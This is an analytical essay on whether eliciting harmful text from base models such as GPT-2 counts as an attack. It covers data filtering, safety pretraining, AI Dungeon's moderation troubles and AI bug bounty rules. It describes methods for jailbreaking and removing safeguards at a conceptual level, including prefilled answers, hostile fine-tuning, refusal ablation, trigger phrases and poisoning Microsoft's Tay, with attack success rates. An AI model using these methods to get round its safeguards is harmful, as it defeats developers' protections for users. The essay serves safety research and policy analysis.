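Some developers now change the corpus to change how the model behaves, most simply by removing harmful text. *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere model, describes removing websites known for sexual content or child sexual abuse material, then using a classifier to remove low-quality text, including other sexual content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out personal information as well as sexual and similar material, and leaves detection of individual kinds of harm to future work. Neither description mentions filtering out racist abuse.

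Filtering works well in some experiments, since no prompt can make a model reveal something it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering made models with up to 6.9 billion parameters more resistant to adversarial prompts, and that it robustly suppressed the targeted capabilities in tests with up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore them.

But a model may be able to infer what the filter removed. *Beyond Safe Data* tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. The corpus could state that a certain drug leads to heart failure, which is useful as a warning, but the paper removed every statement that answered the reverse question of how to cause heart failure. It then trained the model to refuse such questions. Attacks that supplied the start of an answer still succeeded 30.6% of the time, and after further training on harmless data, the model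 gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time. The model had apparently learned to reverse the statements left in the corpus. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

This is a problem for the objector too, because the objection depends on the corpus containing the kind of text that the prompt elicits. If a model produces harmful text of a kind its corpus never contained, we can't excuse the output as imitation. A model might similarly learn hostile attitudes and vocabulary from history books and news reports, and combine them into abuse that nobody had written. We don't need this explanation for GPT-2's racist output, since its corpus included plenty of racist pages.

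Other methods add text as well as removing it. *Safety Pretraining* added rewritten versions of harmful pages, dialogues in which someone declines a harmful request, and lessons about why such requests are wrong. The researchers tested base models on harmful requests reworded as passages to complete, because these models don't follow instructions. The standard base model gave harmful completions 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the one trained on the safer corpus.

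They also tested the ingredients separately, after giving each model chat training that included refusals and then training it on maths problems. The maths training weakens refusals, so the tests show how durable they are.

| Corpus | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
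| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly worse. The researchers suggest that a model that never sees harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan text, in which a more toxic corpus led to a less toxic model after preference training. But both studies used small models, and the difference between 38.8% and 43.8% may not hold for other models.

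Further training can undo even deliberate safety training in the corpus. *Beyond Safe Data* inserts regular judgements of whether the preceding text is safe. This kept the success rate of one hostile form of further training to 7% when the developer controlled the further training and how people ran the model. Without these controls, as when anyone can download the weights, the rate was 79.5%.

### What an attacker would be breaking

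Whether eliciting harm from such a base model defeats a safeguard depends on what its developer did. Suppose a developer adds refusals to the corpus so that the base model will decline harmful requests, and it reliably does. If an altered prompt then gets a harmful answer, this fits the formula for a jailbreak in *Addition by Subtraction*. *Jailbroken* limits the term to "safety-trained" models, but it would be odd to exclude this one just because its safety training happened during pretraining. The developer's aim that the model refuse harmful requests is a specification, even if next-token prediction is still the only training objective.

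Filtering training data is a less clear case. If a developer filters out sexual content and a trigger still elicits it, the output defeats the developer's purpose, so it could count as a breach of the system's objectives. But the prompt hasn't overcome a refusal, and the output may only reflect pages that the filter missed. If the trigger instead elicits racist abuse, which the filter was never meant to remove, the case is almost the same as GPT-2's. We therefore need to know what the developer meant the filter to remove.

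If a base model refuses because refusals got into its training corpus by accident, a prompt that avoids them doesn't violate any specification, unless someone has built a product that relies on them. LLaMA 1 seems to be an example. It has some safety behaviour, but there is no sign that Meta intended it, and describing the speaker differently in the prompt might remove it.

The claim that base models have no safety behaviour fits GPT-2 better than any of these models. GPT-2's corpus predates ChatGPT by years, and the only relevant edit to it that Gehman and colleagues describe is the exclusion of links from offensive forums. Nobody seems to have measured how often GPT-2 refuses harmful requests. An introduction like Pythia's might produce a few refusals, but these would be imitations of characters in web text. The claim fits Pythia and LLaMA 1 less well because they refuse some requests,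 fits Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 poorly, and is false of models like the one in *Safety Pretraining*. For a recent model, the word "base" on a download page doesn't establish that the model had no safety behaviour to break. A researcher has to find out what went into the corpus and why, and measure how often the model refuses before anyone applies a trigger.

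## What developers promised and how base models were used

In the documents it published with GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI warned about biased and abusive text but didn't promise that the model wouldn't write it. Any rule against toxic output had to come from the people who built products on the model.

### OpenAI's statements about GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, calls the model "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the preceding text. The post lists known failures, including repetitive text, sudden changes of topic and stories in which fires burn under water. Abusive text appears in a separate list of malicious uses, which includes automating abusive posts for social media, and not among the failures. OpenAI at first released only a small version of the model because it was concerned about such uses.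 OpenAI thus treated abusive text as something people might produce with a working model rather than as a malfunction, which is close to the objector's view.

OpenAI also wrote a model card for GPT-2, a short document on the model's intended uses and limits. Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium*, a page on a model-sharing site, quotes much of it. OpenAI expected the main users to be researchers studying the behaviour, biases and constraints of language models. It thought writing assistants, games and chatbots were likely secondary uses. But it did not recommend putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless deployers first studied the biases relevant to that use.

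In the instructions that accompanied the code, OpenAI wrote that GPT-2's "robustness and worst case behaviors are not well-understood" and told users to evaluate the model carefully for their own purposes. It also asked to hear from people studying how much problematic content the models had absorbed.

None of this amounts to a specification against toxic output, because a developer who warns users that a model may produce toxic text hasn't promised that it won't. The model card's advice sets a standard for deployers, not for the model. A company could study GPT-2's biases, find that it wrote racist text, and still launch its product without violating the advice as worded.

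Whether a researcher who runs a trigger on a private copy of GPT-2 breaches OpenAI's objectives depends partly on the limits OpenAI stated in these documents. The researcher goes against none of them, because the model's main intended use was studying its biases and constraints.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) placed the burden on products more directly in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release. They described GPT-2 as a trained model and "not a complete interface". They considered it vulnerable to malicious prompts and to "context forcing", in which a long opening steers the style and topic of the output, and wrote that future products would have to allow for this. OpenAI therefore expected hostile prompts before any company had built a large product on GPT-2, but left the companies building products to decide what counted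 as a failure.

GPT-2 can also produce racist text after an ordinary prompt. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the page for the smallest version, gives five completions of a sentence about a white man's job and five about a Black man's. The white man's jobs include plumber and journalist. The Black man's include car salesman and police sergeant, but also slave and monster. Five samples are too few to estimate a rate, but they show deployers what kind of problem to look for. The warning still matters, since a 2026 copy of the page records about 10 million downloads in a single month.

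### AI Dungeon

Developers soon built applications on GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues list tools for completing code and correcting grammar, as well as poetry generators, games and chatbots. OpenAI also mentions Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could type an opening and read GPT-2's continuation. Wallace and colleagues invited readers to try the racist trigger in an online demo of this kind, which involves no third party.

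AI Dungeon, a text adventure game by the Utah startup Latitude, is a better test of what happens in a product. Players type what their character does, and a language model writes the next part of the story. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), the game launched in December 2019 on the open-source version of OpenAI's technology, GPT-2, and gained 100,000 players that month.

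Some players soon complained that the game brought up sexual themes they hadn't asked for, in one case when they tried to travel by mounting a dragon. Within days of the launch, Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton acknowledged that several players had sent him examples that made them deeply uncomfortable. In the early months, players also noticed that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that filtered out suggestions containing certain words, but some players found that the game then wrote erotic scenes with more euphemisms.

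Nobody had attacked the game in these cases. The people harmed were the players, who had typed nothing abusive. The dragon story may have been a reasonable prediction, because "mounting" has a sexual meaning and the web contains a lot of erotic fiction. But the game still failed, because it was supposed to continue the adventure the player had in mind.

In July 2020 Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon, began using GPT-3, which OpenAI sold as a service. OpenAI required most customers to filter out profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but made an exception for Latitude. The following spring, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system had found players typing words that made the game write sexual stories about children. In a later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude instead said that it had learned players were publishing such stories and had itself started discussions with OpenAI. Some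 players were clearly seeking this content, which makes them malicious users rather than third parties.

### Whose rules applied

Latitude had already banned players for generating sexual content about children. By Latitude's account, OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such content too, and Latitude agreed with the change. But OpenAI gave it a choice between building filters very quickly and adopting OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked adult sexual content and fantasy violence, both of which Latitude wanted to allow. Utah Business reported that Latitude generally aimed to help players avoid content they disliked rather than to police their stories.

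Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a compromise that Latitude and OpenAI reached in August 2021. Latitude would use its own AI models to handle requests that triggered OpenAI's filter, so players could continue without filters that went beyond Latitude's policies. A violent scene could break OpenAI's rules and still be acceptable in Latitude's game. Each company had set rules for its own service, so the underlying model's training objective couldn't determine which company was right.

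This is good evidence for the product reply, which holds that a base model's output can violate a product's specification even if the model is not at fault. But breaking a rule isn't always an attack. A player who asked for forbidden content before Latitude installed a filter broke the company's rules but didn't get around any technical restriction. Once the filter was in place, rewording a request to get past it would have been an attack in the sense used by Vassilev and colleagues.

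Enforcing the rules hurt people too. The new filter flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that it also flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and blocked scenes in which a mother hugged her children goodbye. Latitude's staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged. One affected player had been using the game to deal with having been sexually abused as a child.

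Latitude banned some players over text that the model had written. It later admitted that it should have screened unsafe material out of its fine-tuning data. It removed this material and trained a new model, but concluded that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data as well. The game therefore continued to produce forbidden content in players' stories.

### Was there a third-party attack?

In 2021, an outsider gained access to AI Dungeon stories through an ordinary security flaw, unrelated to prompts, that exposed stored text. This person analysed 188,000 adventures and found that 31% contained words suggesting sexual content. That figure isn't a baseline rate for the model, because many players asked for such content.

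AI Dungeon also had multiplayer games, where one player's text could presumably influence what another player read. This might have allowed the kind of attack Dana faced in the email example. But neither Wired nor Vice reports that anyone planted a trigger in someone else's game, and OpenAI's 2019 reports don't describe a trigger attack on any deployed GPT-2 product.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such attack happened. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no direct misuse. They were mainly looking for people who wanted to generate spam, disinformation or abuse, which is different from attacking a product that runs on GPT-2. Their report also appeared in the same year as the trigger paper, so attackers had little time to adopt the method. OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the largest version that November that it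 couldn't be aware of every threat.

Solaiman and colleagues recall an older case in which outsiders made a company's chatbot abusive without using a trigger or a search program. Trolls sent offensive phrases to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that replied to people on Twitter, and it began to post offensive tweets. Microsoft removed it and apologised. Solaiman and colleagues, who describe this method as poisoning Tay's data, thought it was unlikely to work on GPT-2 because the model's training was already finished. They considered malicious prompts a greater risk.

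Anyone with a copy of GPT-2's weights could also generate a large amount of racist text by training the model further on racist writing, which is easier than using a trigger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, working with OpenAI, trained versions of GPT-2 on extremist writing, including white supremacist material, and showed that these versions could generate propaganda.

### What companies pay outsiders to report

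Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The programmes' rules indicate which harmful outputs the companies treat as vulnerabilities.

Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of its AI products that were already possible with other tools, such as getting the answer to a harmful question when that answer was already online. The rule resembles Gilmer and colleagues' point about knocking over stop signs. A later Google programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues entirely, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, although Google still encourages people to report them. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* adds that Google wants reports of content such as hate speech to go through its standard feedback channels.

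OpenAI has a similar rule in its safety bug bounty. It won't pay for jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* notes that OpenAI also runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward in one of these campaigns to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge (OpenAI, 2026).

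By these standards, the racist trigger would probably earn nothing if someone ran it on a private copy of GPT-2, because it defeats no safeguard and similar text is easy to find. The same trigger in a stranger's email program might qualify as a direct path to user harm, but only if the company could do something specific about it.

However, these rules don't determine what counts as an attack. Google's later programme excludes jailbreaks, which are attacks under every definition considered earlier. A company may exclude a problem because it is too common, too hard to fix or better handled by another team. OpenAI's rules also treat jailbreaks differently depending on the harm. Making a chatbot swear and making it help with a biological weapon can both overcome a trained refusal, but OpenAI offers $50,000 only for the second.

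### What a model can do without safeguards

If a developer releases a model's weights, users can remove its refusal training. Evaluators therefore want to know what the model can do afterwards, as well as how often it refuses when used as intended. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in 2025, provides software for measuring the difference, called the safety gap.

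The toolkit removes safeguards either by training the model further on examples of compliant answers or by refusal ablation, which suppresses the activity inside the model associated with refusing. It then tests the model's knowledge, its compliance with harmful requests and the general quality of its writing. The writing test is useful because careless removal of safeguards could damage the model and make it seem less dangerous than it is.

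FAR.AI's researchers tried this on instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. To measure compliance, they selected the questions that a safety classifier considered dangerous and rewrote them as open-ended requests. They then calculated

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

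The original models tended to refuse, but the versions with safeguards removed mostly complied. Larger models were more accurate, so their effective dangerous capability without safeguards was also higher, and the safety gap widened with model size.

The table applies the formula to three imaginary models. A base model has no refusal training to remove, so in this simplified example its compliance stays the same.

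| Model | Accuracy | Compliance before and after removal | Effective capability before and after removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 30% | 90%, 90% | 27%, 27% | 0 points |
| Large chat model | 70% | 10%, 90% | 7%, 63% | 56 points |
| Large base model | 70% | 90%, 90% | 63%, 63% | 0 points |

A safety gap measures how much harmful capability a model's safeguards hold back, so a small gap can mean either that the model is harmless or that it has no safeguards. Both base models have a gap of zero, but the large one could give much more help to someone planning harm. The objection to calling the GPT-2 experiment an attack is that GPT-2 had no safeguards to break. Even if this is right, a model without safeguards may still be unsafe to release.

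The formula is only a rough guide. If each question has four options, random guessing will get about 25% right, so most of the small model's 27% could come from guessing. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model answers open-ended requests as accurately as multiple-choice questions. FAR.AI designed the toolkit for chat models, but base models don't always answer requests, and some refuse many of them, so their measured gap may not be exactly zero.

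In 2019, OpenAI considered what people could do with GPT-2's weights when deciding whether to release them. Its partners at Cornell University surveyed people about how credible they found the model's writing. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the largest one. It based the decision on how much the new model would add to what people could already do, and that comparison didn't involve a trigger or jailbreak.

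### Who is responsible?

Wallace and colleagues ended their paper by asking who is responsible when a model produces egregious output after a seemingly benign input. The dragon story is a better example of this than their own trigger, which names a racial group and looks strange to any reader.

OpenAI has some responsibility for what GPT-2 learned, because it chose the training corpus. It published a list of the 1,000 most common web domains in the corpus but not the corpus itself, so companies that used GPT-2 couldn't check what the corpus contained. But they could test the model's output, as OpenAI had advised, and they decided who would see it and what to filter. When a company built a product on GPT-2, it seems fair to hold that company mainly responsible for abusive output that ordinary testing would have revealed.

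The division of responsibility is less clear for GPT-3, because OpenAI ran the model itself, decided which customers had to use its filters, and exempted Latitude. Latitude accepted that it was accountable for choosing its partners, but OpenAI had much more control over its GPT-3 service than over a downloaded copy of GPT-2.

If someone plants a trigger in another person's software, the attacker deserves most of the blame. The operator may share it if the software sends out text without checking it, since OpenAI had warned about malicious prompts and Wallace and colleagues had published the method for finding triggers. The user is the least responsible, but the text goes out under their name. AI Dungeon's bans show how easily an operator can blame the wrong person. If Dana's email provider automatically suspended accounts that sent racist messages, it would punish her for what the attacker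 did, unless its records separated what she typed from what the model suggested.
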